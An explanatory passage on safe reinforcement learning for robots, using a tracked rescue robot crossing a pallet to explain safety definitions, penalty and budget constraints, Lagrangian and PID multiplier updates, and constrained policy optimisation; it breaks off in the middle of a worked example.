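# Safe reinforcement learning in robotics: hard constraints, cautious simulators, and tasks that tell good, bad and unsafe policies apart

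## How a robot learns by trial and error, and what can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The method suits robots because scoring a movement is often much easier than writing down the motor commands that produce it. But a robot can break, it often works near people, and the score covers only what its designer thought to include. Safe reinforcement learning deals with these problems. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to keep performance reasonable, respect safety constraints, or both, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The terms policy, return and constraint are easiest to understand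 through the example of a particular robot.

### A tracked robot and a pallet

The robot is a search-and-rescue vehicle at the Czech Technical University in Prague. It drives on tracks and has flippers, short tracked arms at the front and rear that tilt up and down to help it over obstacles. A human operator can tilt them by remote control, but *Controlling Robot Morphology from Incomplete Measurements* (2016) gives the heavy mental load on the operator as the reason to automate the work. Researchers at the university are still weighing how much to automate, and Číhala, Pecka and colleagues (2025) proposed a framework for comparing the options fairly in *Manual, Semi or Fully Autonomous Flipper Control?*. In *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues (2016) gave the robot the narrow task of crossing a standard wooden pallet with no prior knowledge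 of how to do it.

At each moment the robot works from two measurements: the pitch of its body (how far the nose points up or down) and the height of the ground about 20 cm ahead, which it reads from a map that its laser scans build up as it drives. Together these make up the *state*. The *action* is a pair of target angles, one for the front flippers and one for the rear. The *policy* is the rule that turns state into action, and here it is about as simple as a rule can be:

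front angle = a + b × pitch + c × height ahead

rear angle = d + e × pitch + f × height ahead

Learning to cross the pallet means finding six good numbers. Much current work replaces these two lines with a neural network, which has thousands or millions of numbers instead of six, but the kind of search is the same.

A *rollout* is one run of a policy from start to finish. In this task it lasts 30 seconds. The robot starts in front of the pallet, a fixed program drives it forward at constant speed, and the policy moves the flippers. The *reward* is the distance the robot covers in the 30 seconds. A poor flipper posture lowers the reward by making the tracks slip and straining the motors, and a very poor one leaves the robot stuck against the edge of the pallet.

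Many tasks pay out reward at every step and not once at the end, and then the learner has to add it up. García and Fernández give the usual sum:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away gets about 35% of its full weight. Rollouts of the same policy are never exactly the same, because a track might slip or the robot might start a centimetre to the left. Learning therefore aims to maximise the *expected return*, the average of R over all the rollouts the policy could produce.

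The algorithm learns in a loop. On each pass, it picks some policies, runs a rollout with each, records the rewards, and moves its search towards the policies that did well.

Nothing in this loop protects the robot. A robot that falls off the pallet scores the same as one that comes down gently, if both cover the same distance in thirty seconds. Averaging can also hide bad outcomes. García and Fernández reproduce an example from Heger (1994) in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and a worst outcome of 44, while another has 310 for both (leaving out a small term that the two expected returns share). A learner that maximises expected return chooses the first policy for one extra point on average, despite its much lower worst outcome.

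A learner also has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not know. A standard method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with some small probability ε at each step. García and Fernández point out that most exploration methods do not account for risk, and that in helicopter hovering they may crash the helicopter repeatedly. They add that, without outside knowledge, a learner that explores at random has to visit a disastrous state before it can identify that state as one to avoid.

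### Why most of the trials happen in a simulator

Learning to cross the pallet took about 2,000 rollouts. At 30 seconds each, that is nearly 17 hours of driving, not counting the time spent carrying the robot back to the start. Early in the search, nobody knows which policies will topple the robot. Pecka and colleagues cite danger and wear as the reasons to keep this type of search off real hardware.

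Researchers ran most of this trial and error in a *simulator*, a program that computes how the robot would move, because a simulated robot can fall repeatedly without being damaged. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei described training mostly or entirely in simulation as typical for the field.

But a simulator is never completely accurate. The one for the pallet treated the tracks as rigid conveyor belts, represented the body with boxes and cylinders, and used hand-estimated masses and friction values. The difference between how the simulator and the real robot respond to the same actions is called the *sim-to-real gap*. Pecka and colleagues report a mean reward of 0.80 in simulation once learning had settled. In a first round of ten rollouts on the real robot, the mean was 0.73. It rose to 0.85 after the algorithm had also learned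 from real rollouts.

That is weak evidence, since the first real rollouts varied by ±0.10, which is more than the drop itself. It also concerns only errors in simulated distance, which a few real rollouts will correct. Errors in the simulated force of a landing are more serious, because the robot may break during the real rollout that reveals them.

Yang writes in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many real-world problems have no adequate simulator. Ray and colleagues expected in 2019 that, because people are so hard to simulate, tasks involving them would push training into the real world, where a robot's mistakes have consequences.

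### Safe while learning, and safe afterwards

A robot's safety while it learns is separate from the safety of the policy it ends up with. A simulated robot may topple a thousand times while learning a policy that never topples. On hardware, an engineer with a stop button can keep every trial harmless, but the finished policy may still be unsafe when it runs without the engineer.

Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022) describes a legged robot that learned on real hardware with a safeguard of this sort. When the robot entered a trigger state, a separate recovery policy took over from the learning policy. Use of the recovery policy fell from 20% to near 0% as the robot learned an efficient gait, but only from about 82.5% to 67.5% as it learned to balance on two legs. The reward for balancing was still improving, but a policy that triggers recovery that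 often presumably shouldn't run without the safeguard.

Ray and colleagues make this distinction in their recommendations for testing. They recommend separate figures for how well the finished policy does the task, whether it stays within its limits, and the average *cost* over the whole of training. Cost is a number, separate from the reward, that records breaches of a safety limit. A laboratory can mostly ignore the training figure if it trains entirely in simulation, but not if it trains on the robot.

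### What counts as safe

All of this assumes that somebody has said what "safe" means, and the literature has several answers.

The most natural is a list of forbidden situations, so that a robot is safe if it never enters one. Gu, Yang and colleagues, in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace this definition to a 2008 paper and describe it as humans labelling states "safe" or "unsafe". The paper itself, by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, is subtler than that. Its subject is the control of industrial plants such as gas turbines. It sets a threshold on the reward, and any transition that earns less than the threshold is *fatal*. The labels on states then follow by logic:

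- A state is *supercritical* if no policy starting from it can guarantee that a fatal transition will never occur.
- A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical but offers at least one action that might lead to a fatal transition or a supercritical state.
- Every other state is *safe*.

A safe policy takes only safe actions in safe states, and from a critical state it returns to a safe one in a finite number of steps without anything fatal happening on the way.

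This machinery is needed because supercritical states can have high rewards. In the simulated turbine that Hans and colleagues use, the controller can raise or lower the fuel setting by 0.05 per step, and the combustion chamber hums. At each step the humming multiplies by roughly twice the new fuel setting, so it grows whenever fuel is above 0.5. At a fuel setting of 0.95 with humming at 0.5, the reward is about 3.6, almost the best available. Even if the controller then cuts the fuel as fast as it can, by the paper's equations the humming still goes to 0.9, 1.5, 2.4, 3.7, 5.1, 6.7 and 8.0, and at the seventh step the reward drops below the damage threshold of −1. Damage was already unavoidable when every reading still looked fine. Similarly, a robot tipping over the far edge of a pallet may be unable to avoid a fall, although nothing has hit the ground yet.

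Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argue in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that safety should not be defined by sorting states or actions into safe and unsafe. An action with a small chance of disaster may be acceptable once, but a policy that repeats it forever is certain to cause disaster eventually. The state and action are the same in both cases, so safety has to be a property of the policy. This objection applies only if the designer tolerates some risk. Hans and colleagues avoid it by ruling out every action with any probability of a fatal transition, but this may leave an outdoor robot with no permitted actions, since a stone can always shift under its track.

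Moldovan and Abbeel's own definition of safety is based on the robot's ability to return home. Most theory of exploration assumes that a learner can reach any state from any other, and so can recover from any mistake, but a crashed helicopter cannot recover. They therefore call a policy δ-safe if, when someone interrupts it at a random moment, the robot can switch to a return policy and reach its home state, such as a safe landing for a helicopter, with probability at least δ.

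The probability has to cover what the robot does not know about the world. Imagine a ramp that is either always too slippery to climb or never slippery, with even odds. A robot that goes down it has a one-in-two chance of staying at the bottom for good. Averaging the two possibilities hides this risk, because it describes a ramp that the robot can climb on half its attempts, so the robot would eventually get back up if it kept trying. Moldovan and Abbeel use a counter-example of this form to show that average probabilities are not enough to establish safety, and they fault Hans and colleagues for relying on a best estimate and ignoring how uncertain it is. Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for the general case. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm searches a smaller set of policies that it can prove safe, and may explore less well as a result.

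Pecka and colleagues reject the return requirement as "too strict", because it rules out every task where the robot cannot return to the start or nobody wants it to. Ray and colleagues agree that it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones, though they accept it as a rule of thumb for some robots. For rescue work the objection seems right. A robot that drops into a cellar it cannot climb out of, and finds a survivor there, has done its job. The requirement can also allow harm. If the state consists only of pitch and ground height, as it does at the pallet, a robot that cracks a sensor and drives back to the start still meets the requirement. A designer could fix some of this by choosing a different home state or adding damage to the state, but someone would again have to specify which outcomes are acceptable.

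Under the remaining definition, which García and Fernández call the constrained criterion, the designer states one or more limits, and the learner looks for the highest return among the policies that keep them. A limit can concern almost anything, including the probability of getting home, so Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement is a special case. At the pallet, a rollout is unsafe if the robot topples over, hits the ground or the obstacle hard (which shows up as sharp deceleration), or strikes something with a delicate part such as a sensor. Ray and colleagues proposed constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements, and Gu and colleagues say safe reinforcement learning often takes this form.

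This approach depends on well-chosen limits. García and Fernández warn that a threshold can easily be too permissive or too restrictive. The approach also doesn't protect against dangers that nobody thought to set a limit for.

### Good, bad and unsafe policies

Once the limits exist, we can judge any policy separately on whether it does the task and whether it stays within the limits.

| Does the task? | Keeps the limits? | At the pallet | Term |
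|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The robot climbs over and comes down gently | Good |
| Yes | No | The robot crosses and slams into the floor | Unsafe |
| No | Yes | The robot pushes against the edge and stays there | Bad |
| No | No | The robot rears up and topples backwards | Bad and unsafe |

A *bad* policy fails at the task, whether or not it is safe. An *unsafe* policy breaks a limit, however high its reward. A *good* policy succeeds at the task without breaking a limit. This definition of "good" is stricter than that of Pecka and colleagues, who use "good" and "bad" for the task alone.

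The distance covered in 30 seconds identifies the robot that never got past the edge, which is harmless but useless. It does not distinguish the gentle crossing from the violent one, and if the violent one is slightly faster, it earns the highest reward.

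## What a safety constraint permits: penalties, budgets and hard limits

To stop the learner from choosing the violent crossing, the designer has to write the safety limit into the learning problem. The several ways to do this permit very different amounts of damage, so a policy that counts as good under one may count as unsafe under another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot has found three ways to cross the pallet:

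| Policy | Expected reward | Chance of damage per crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.80 | 0 |
| Quick | 0.90 | 1% |
| Reckless | 0.95 | 10% |

C is the total cost of a rollout, discounted in the same way as the total reward R, and cₜ is the cost at step t. A step's cost is never negative, and in the simplest case it is 1 if the robot breaks a limit at that step and 0 otherwise. E[…] is an expected value and P(…) is a probability, both taken over all the rollouts a policy could produce. In the pallet example, a damaged crossing has a total cost of 1, so the three policies have expected costs of 0, 0.01 and 0.10.

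*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven types of constraint. The table shows the main forms, ordered roughly from weakest to strictest. At the top is a penalty, which is technically not a constraint.

| Form | Formula | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | maximise E[R] − λE[C] | Any breach that earns more reward than it costs |
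| Expected cost budget | E[C] ≤ d | Any pattern of breaches with an average cost of d or less |
| Bound on any breach | P(cₜ > 0 at some step) ≤ δ | Breaches of any length or severity, in a share δ of rollouts |
| Zero cost | P(C = 0) = 1 | No breaches |
| Limit at every step | P(cₜ ≤ ξ) = 1 for every t | Costs up to ξ, at any number of steps |

### Putting a price on damage

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The designer subtracts λ from the reward for each unit of cost. The careful policy then scores 0.80 whatever λ is, the quick one scores 0.90 − 0.01λ, and the reckless one scores 0.95 − 0.10λ.

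The careful policy outscores the reckless one once λ exceeds 1.5, but it outscores the quick one only once λ exceeds 10. This makes it easy to set the penalty too low. A designer who checks λ = 2 against the reckless policy will think the penalty is high enough, because the reckless policy now scores 0.75. But the learner will choose the quick policy, which scores 0.88 and damages the robot about once per hundred crossings.

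The penalty λ has to exceed the extra reward divided by the extra risk, so rarer damage needs a larger penalty. If the quick policy caused damage once in a thousand crossings, λ would have to be above 100. The designer knows neither the extra reward nor the extra risk before training. Ray and colleagues point out more generally that a designer cannot convert a desired level of safety into the right penalty and check it before running the algorithm.

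A very large penalty causes a different problem. With λ = 11, a half-trained policy that earns 0.40 and damages the robot in 20% of crossings scores −1.8, while a robot that never moves scores 0. Ray and colleagues warn that the robot may fail to learn anything if the penalty is too severe.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Subtracting the cost from the reward kept the average cost under the benchmark's limit in seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. A method that adjusts the weight on the cost during training stayed under the limit in seven, eight and eight tasks respectively, although its rewards were low.

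A penalty can work if its weight is right. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to squat without letting its body sink too low. A standard algorithm with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe as their constrained method and earned about as much reward. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they found no clear way to choose it in advance. When they trained a drone to avoid obstacles, raising the penalties made the standard algorithm's training unstable.

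Control theory has a more encouraging result for convex problems, where any locally best solution is also the best overall. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes controllers that may exceed a limit but are penalized for the excess. In a convex problem, a large enough penalty gives exactly the same solution as a strict limit, provided that some solution stays within the limit. If none does, the penalized controller can still choose an action, while a strictly limited one cannot. However, optimizing a neural network policy is not a convex problem, and the designer still has to find out how large the penalty must be.

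### A budget for expected cost

A budget lets the designer state the acceptable amount of cost directly, with no exchange rate between damage and distance. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with its own budget, and the learner has to solve:

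maximise E[R], subject to E[C₁] ≤ d₁, E[C₂] ≤ d₂, and so on

Ray and colleagues call the CMDP the de facto standard for describing which policies are acceptable, and Tomilin and colleagues report that a bound on expected cost is still the most widely used form.

Suppose the designer of the pallet task allows a 5% risk of damage, so d = 0.05. The reckless policy is over budget. The quick policy is within it, but leaves four percentage points unused. The learner can do better by choosing at random before each crossing, using the reckless policy with probability p and the quick one otherwise. The whole budget is spent when

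0.10p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.05

which gives p = 4/9. The expected reward is then 4/9 × 0.95 + 5/9 × 0.90, or about 0.92. Alternating evenly between reckless and careful also uses the full 5%, but earns only 0.875.

The best solution therefore never uses the careful policy, the only one that never damages the robot. It would include careful crossings only if the budget were below 1%. The first percentage point of risk raises the reward by 0.10, while the next nine together raise it by 0.05, so a learner will always accept that first point if the budget allows it.

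A designer may set 5% as an upper limit and hope for much less, but the learner has no reason to leave any of the budget unused as long as more risk brings more reward. No fixed penalty makes this mixture the single best choice. Below λ = 5/9 the learner picks reckless, between 5/9 and 10 it picks quick, and at exactly 5/9 the two score the same.

The other weakness of a budget is that it applies to an average. Suppose the budget is 25 unsafe steps per rollout of 1,000 steps, with no discounting. One policy breaks the limit for 25 steps in every rollout. This might be a robot that clips the edge of a puddle on every trip. Another policy keeps the limit in 39 rollouts out of 40 and breaks it at all 1,000 steps in the fortieth. This might be a robot that occasionally lands on its back and stays there. Both policies have an expected cost of 25, so both are within budget.

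### A bound on the probability of any breach

A designer who wants most rollouts to be completely free of breaches can limit the probability that a rollout contains one:

P(cₜ > 0 at some step t) ≤ δ

Wachi and colleagues call this a joint chance constraint. With δ = 5%, the robot that clips the puddle every time fails the constraint, while the one that lands on its back in 2.5% of rollouts satisfies it. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each outcome causes. The constraint doesn't account for how long a breach lasts or how bad it is, and breaches after the first in a rollout make no difference.

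Each rollout at the pallet has a cost of either 0 or 1, so the expected cost equals the probability of damage. The mixture of reckless and quick crossings is still the best policy under a 5% bound.

The bound applies to each rollout separately, and the risk builds up as the robot repeats the task. At 5% per crossing, the chance of at least one damaged crossing in a hundred is over 99%. Even for the quick policy, at 1% per crossing, that chance is 63%. To have a 95% chance of completing a hundred crossings undamaged, a robot needs a risk of about 0.05% per crossing.

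Learning directly from this kind of constraint is difficult. Mestres and colleagues found that it tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse: each rollout gives a single yes or no. A common way round the difficulty is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps, because

P(any breach) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

If a policy averages no more than 0.05 unsafe steps per rollout, at most 5% of its rollouts can contain a breach. Mestres and colleagues' humanoid chooses 50 actions a second for ten seconds, or 500 steps per rollout, so an average of 0.05 would mean one unsafe step in 10,000. A budget of 25 unsafe steps per rollout is 500 times larger and does not limit the probability of a breach, because every rollout could contain one without exceeding the budget.

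This substitute is conservative. If a typical breach lasts 20 steps, a budget of 0.05 unsafe steps allows a breach in only 0.25% of rollouts, although the designer was willing to accept 5%.

Discounting has the opposite effect, because it gives less weight to breaches late in the rollout. Mestres and colleagues derive a formula for how much this weakens the guarantee. Over 500 steps with γ = 0.999, a nominal 5% bound becomes about 6.5%. With γ = 0.99, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. They still used discounting in their experiments because it worked better in practice, and they describe their theoretical guarantees as loose compared with the safety the robots achieved.

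### Zero cost, and limits at every step

A *hard constraint* is a limit that the policy may never break, written P(C = 0) = 1. Only the careful policy meets it, and doing so lowers the reward from 0.92 to 0.80. Wachi and colleagues note that constraints that must hold with probability one usually give more safety and less reward than constraints on an average.

Because cost is never negative, it can average zero only if it is zero in practically every rollout. A CMDP with a budget of zero therefore allows the same policies as a hard constraint. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use this fact in *SB-TRPO* to apply both ordinary CMDP algorithms and a new one of their own to hard constraints.

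A limit that applies to every rollout can also be greater than zero. The condition P(C ≤ ξ) = 1 caps the total cost of each rollout at ξ, not just the average across rollouts. A designer might use it to keep a robot's energy use within its battery's capacity.

The last row of the table caps the cost of each step. If the cost only counts breaches and the cap is zero, this is the same as requiring zero total cost. A per-step cap differs from a total budget when the cost measures a physical quantity such as the force of an impact. For example, a budget of 20 units of impact per rollout allows ten knocks of 2 units or one of 20. A cap of 3 units per step forbids the heavy knock but allows any number of light ones, so neither rule is stricter in general. The right choice depends on whether damage comes from accumulated strain or from one blow.

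Wachi and colleagues also describe a weaker version, which caps the average cost at each step, E[cₜ] ≤ ξₜ. This version can permit one hard landing in twenty if the other nineteen are soft enough to keep the average within the cap.

They prove that a cap on the total can always be rewritten as a cap on each step, by using whatever remains of the budget as the limit for the next step. If a robot has used 70 units of energy from a battery of 100, its next action may use at most 30. (With discounting, the remainder is also divided by γ at each step.)

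Step limits are practical because a controller can check them while the robot is moving, which is the basis of the safety filters described later. Wachi and colleagues observe that methods that guarantee safety during training as well as afterwards typically use them. But checking only the current reading is not enough, because damage may already be unavoidable by the time the reading reaches the limit, as in Hans and colleagues' gas turbine. The policy therefore has to act well before that point.

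### Where a robot's limits come from

All these formulas require someone to decide what counts as a cost. Ray and colleagues follow safety engineers, who try to keep a system away from circumstances that lead to harm.

Some of these circumstances depend on the robot's parts, since motors can produce only so much torque and joints can turn only so fast. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) sets limits on both torque and joint speed for a legged robot that also handles objects.

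Other limits protect the robot's balance. When Mestres and colleagues' humanoid walks, it must keep the base of its body at least 0.67 m above the ground and tilt it no more than about 20° sideways or 29° forwards or backwards. It must also keep the centre of pressure under its feet inside the area the feet enclose. Posture limits can depend on the task. When the same robot crawls, its base and head must stay below 0.2 m.

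Other limits protect the surroundings or confine the robot to part of them. Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark assigns a cost when a robot collides with an obstacle, leaves the permitted area, or touches the ground with a leg it should keep raised. It also sets speed limits relative to the speed that a robot with the same body reaches without constraints. This makes the tasks comparable across robots, but the limits are not based on the speed at which a collision would hurt somebody.

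Most of these limits are proxies for harm. If the walking humanoid's body dips to 0.66 m, it has broken the limit but has not fallen. Similarly, a designer can set the deceleration limit at the pallet at the point where parts start to break, or well below it. Occasional breaches may be acceptable if the limit leaves a wide margin before damage occurs, but they should not be allowed if it is set at the point of damage.

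### The argument over positive budgets

In their 2019 benchmark, Ray and colleagues left the choice of budget to the human designer. For their own experiments they used a budget of 25 in rollouts of 1,000 steps, so a policy could break a limit at 2.5% of its steps on average. Others adopted the number, and Tomilin and colleagues still call a policy safe if its average cost is below 25.

Wagner and colleagues object to this practice, arguing that in many safety-critical settings any cost above zero means a catastrophic failure, and that no number of such failures is acceptable. A robot working next to people must not hit them at all, so keeping the average number of collisions low is the wrong goal. Wagner and colleagues also argue that researchers who set a positive budget confuse a requirement of the task with a setting they tune to make an algorithm work.

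To see what a budget does in practice, they retrained existing algorithms with a limit of 15 instead of zero. On the easier tasks, the policies became much less safe, roughly in line with the new limit, and earned little extra reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly, but safety clearly fell. This matches the prediction from the pallet example that learners use the budget they get, even when it adds very little reward.

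The objection is strongest when a unit of cost stands for real harm, but in these benchmarks it often does not. In Ray and colleagues' tasks, a robot incurs a cost for touching a vase and for each step it spends inside a marked circle on the ground, though the circle has no physical effect on it. Their experiments add both costs to the same total, even though 25 steps in a circle might be tolerable and 25 steps of hitting vases would not be. An engineer can therefore learn very little from a score below 25 about the risk of using the policy on a real robot.

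Wagner and colleagues accept that budgets suit costs that build up gradually, and give wear and energy as examples. Wear fits well, since a track wears out over hundreds of rollouts and the average wear determines how often somebody has to replace it. Their battery example is weaker, because a robot whose *average* energy use equals its battery's capacity may run out of power on about half its missions. It would be better to limit the total in every rollout, or to use a constraint that Gu and colleagues list, which requires the total to stay within the limit with at least a chosen probability.

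A more basic reply is that the careful crossing has zero risk only because the example assumes it. Nobody can guarantee zero risk in an uncertain world. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* distinguishes guarantees that hold for all admissible disturbances from guarantees that hold with some probability. Somebody has to decide in advance which disturbances are admissible, such as how slippery the ground might be and how hard the wind might blow, and the guarantee doesn't apply outside that range. If the range has no upper limit, there may be no policy that meets a hard constraint.

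Testing cannot establish zero risk either. The lunar robot broke none of its hard constraints in 5,000 test episodes. That is a strong result, but at 95% confidence it is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.06% per episode, and this bound applies only to conditions like those in the test.

Current algorithms do not achieve zero cost even when that is the target. Wagner and colleagues compared eleven algorithms, including their own, with this target. On the two hardest navigation tasks, the safest one still broke a limit in more than one rollout in ten, and its average reward was negative. Gu and colleagues had warned that setting the bound at zero may lead to poor reward. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the robot is in use.

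If each unit of cost represents a serious harm, such as an injury, the designer should set the budget to zero rather than to a positive number like 25. The designer should then measure how often the trained policy fails and decide whether that rate is acceptable. A positive budget allows the learner to cause harm that it might have been able to avoid.

A robot can have both kinds of limit. The lunar robot has hard constraints against outright failure and soft ones on things such as speed. It exceeded its body speed limit 11.58% of the time. The lunar study attributes this partly to enforcing limits in probability and partly to a conflict between the limit and the speeds the robot was told to reach. The study also notes that this percentage does not show how far over the limit the robot went.

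*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where a single breach would be catastrophic, but warns that they need accurate models and make the robot more cautious. It calls soft limits appropriate for preferences and for breaches the robot can recover from, such as going slightly too fast. At the pallet, that would mean a hard limit on toppling or striking a sensor, and a budget for wear on the tracks.

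## Learning a policy under a constraint

After the designer sets a limit, the algorithm has to find a policy that stays within it. It can't calculate a policy's expected cost directly from the neural network's weights, so it has to estimate that cost by running rollouts and averaging their costs, and repeat this after every change to the policy.

Most methods for this use *gradients*. From a batch of rollouts, the algorithm estimates how a small change to each number in the policy would affect the expected reward. These estimates form the reward gradient, the direction of change that raises reward fastest. The same rollouts also give a cost gradient. The two often point roughly the same way, because going faster increases both the distance covered and the force of the landing. The methods below differ mainly in how they balance raising reward against limiting cost.

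### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method starts from the penalty described earlier, where the learner maximises E[R] − λE[C]. The designer no longer chooses λ, though. The algorithm adjusts it during training, and λ is then known as a Lagrange multiplier. In the form given by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, training alternates between two steps:

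1. Change the policy slightly in the direction that raises E[R] − λE[C].
2. Measure the average cost C of recent rollouts, compare it with the budget d, and update the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + K × (C − d))

K is a step size. If the measured cost is 40, the budget is 25 and K is 0.01, λ rises by 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 0.15, for example from 0.50 to 0.65. The next policy update then gives more weight to cost. If the cost later falls to 20, λ drops by 0.05. The maximum with zero stops λ from going negative, which would reward the robot for causing damage.

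The update works less well when the budget is zero. Measured cost can't fall below zero, so λ can rise but never fall. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result then depends heavily on λ's initial value. A small value may allow unsafe behaviour, while a large one can leave the robot too cautious for the rest of training.

### Why the cost swings around the budget

Suppose training starts with a cost of 40 and a budget of 25. The multiplier λ rises at every update until the cost has fallen to 25. λ is then at its highest, so the policy keeps cutting cost well below the budget and gives up reward it could have kept. While the cost is below 25, λ falls. It is at its lowest when the cost climbs back to 25, so the cost overshoots the budget again.

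Stooke and colleagues saw such swings, or an overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the tasks they tried from Safety Gym, the set of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues released. They use control theory to explain this behavior. The update to λ responds only to the sum of past errors, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller is known to oscillate. The proofs that the Lagrangian method eventually finds a good policy don't rule out going over budget during training. They assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, so the learner may go through many over-budget policies before the penalty takes full effect.

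The pallet example shows another reason for the swings. With a 5% budget, the best solution was to mix reckless and quick crossings, which score the same when λ is 5/9. A learner that finds the best single policy again after every change in λ picks reckless whenever λ is below 5/9, which puts it 0.05 over budget and raises λ. Whenever λ is above 5/9, it picks quick, which puts it 0.04 under budget and lowers λ. These changes balance in the long run if it picks reckless in four updates out of nine. The average risk over training then meets the budget exactly, but each policy has a risk of either 10% or 1%, and which one the designer gets depends on when training stops. A real learner moves in smaller steps and can learn to randomise, so its swings should be smaller.

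Stooke and colleagues' remedy is to borrow the standard industrial controller, called PID for its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

λ = max(0, K_P × (C − d) + K_I × (running sum of C − d) + K_D × (rise in C since the last update))

Suppose K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1, the running sum is 100, and the cost has risen from 34 to 40 against a budget of 25. The excess of 15 brings the running sum to 115, so λ is 1.5 + 1.15 + 0.6 = 3.25. If the next measured cost is 25, the proportional and derivative terms become zero and λ drops to 1.15. The integral term alone would have given 1.15 both times. The other two terms therefore raise λ sharply while the cost is too high or rising, and stop adding to it as soon as the cost falls back to the budget.

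In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, adding the proportional term damped the swings at every plotted budget, from 50 to 200, and kept the reward high. Adding the derivative term also removed the initial overshoot. A much larger K_I removed the swings too, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot received less reward.

Later evidence is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary update, even after considerable tuning. Tomilin and colleagues found that the PID version exceeded the budget by less during training on every task where at least one version exceeded it. The benefit is probably real, but it seems to depend on the task and the tuning.

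### Constrained policy optimisation

A Lagrangian learner corrects the cost after it has gone wrong. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced, tries to keep every new policy within budget. At each update it looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward that meets two conditions:

- its estimated cost is at most d
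- its distance from the current policy is at most δ

The second condition is needed because the estimates come from rollouts of the current policy. The algorithm estimates how the cost would change if the robot chose some actions more often and others less often in the states it already visits. A very different policy would visit other states, where the estimate would be unreliable. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, averaged over the states the current policy visits. The set of policies within the permitted distance is the *trust region*.

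Solving this problem exactly for a neural network takes too much computation. CPO treats reward and cost as linear near the current policy and the distance as quadratic, which makes the problem easy to solve. It then shortens the proposed step until the estimates from the rollouts satisfy both conditions. Like the Lagrangian method, CPO uses a multiplier, but it computes the multiplier from scratch at every update, so errors from earlier updates don't build up in it.

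Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far over budget one update can go:

cost of new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest extra cost, in any state, that the robot can expect from choosing one action by the new policy and then going back to the old one. The guarantee is weak at realistic settings. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which Wagner and colleagues use when they test CPO, the permitted excess is about 1,400 × ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100. With a budget of 25, the bound is higher than that maximum once ε is above about 0.054, so it guarantees nothing.

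Achiam and colleagues allowed for such errors by adding a safety margin. A learned model predicts the probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. The algorithm adds this probability to the cost and constrains the sum, which is larger than the true cost.

In experiments on constrained policy optimization (CPO), simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. CPO held the cost close to the limit. A Lagrangian learner kept a four-legged robot roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and the cost jumped before the multiplier could adjust. Fixed penalties did worse on the same task. A penalty of 1 led to very large costs, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

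Stooke and colleagues note, however, that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in a later comparison by Ray and colleagues.

### How recovery can lock in a low reward

Because its estimates contain errors, CPO sometimes exceeds its cost budget, and no policy in the trust region would bring it back within budget. It then takes a *recovery step*, ignoring reward and moving as far as the trust region allows in the direction that reduces cost fastest. With a positive budget, CPO may need only a few of these steps, but with a budget of zero, it can keep taking them throughout training.

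Wagner and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-state decision problem, which we can picture as a rescue robot at a doorway. In the first state, the robot either enters the room, where the reward is, or stays outside. In the second, it is inside and moves either carelessly, which incurs a cost, or carefully, which doesn't. The best policy always enters and always moves carefully, so it gets the full reward at zero cost.

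Suppose the untrained robot enters half the time and is careless half the time it is inside, so 25% of its rollouts contain a breach. It can lower this share by entering less often or by being careful more often, and doing both lowers it fastest. A recovery step never makes the robot enter more often, because that would raise the share of rollouts with a breach as long as there is any chance of carelessness, and it would also use up some of the permitted distance.

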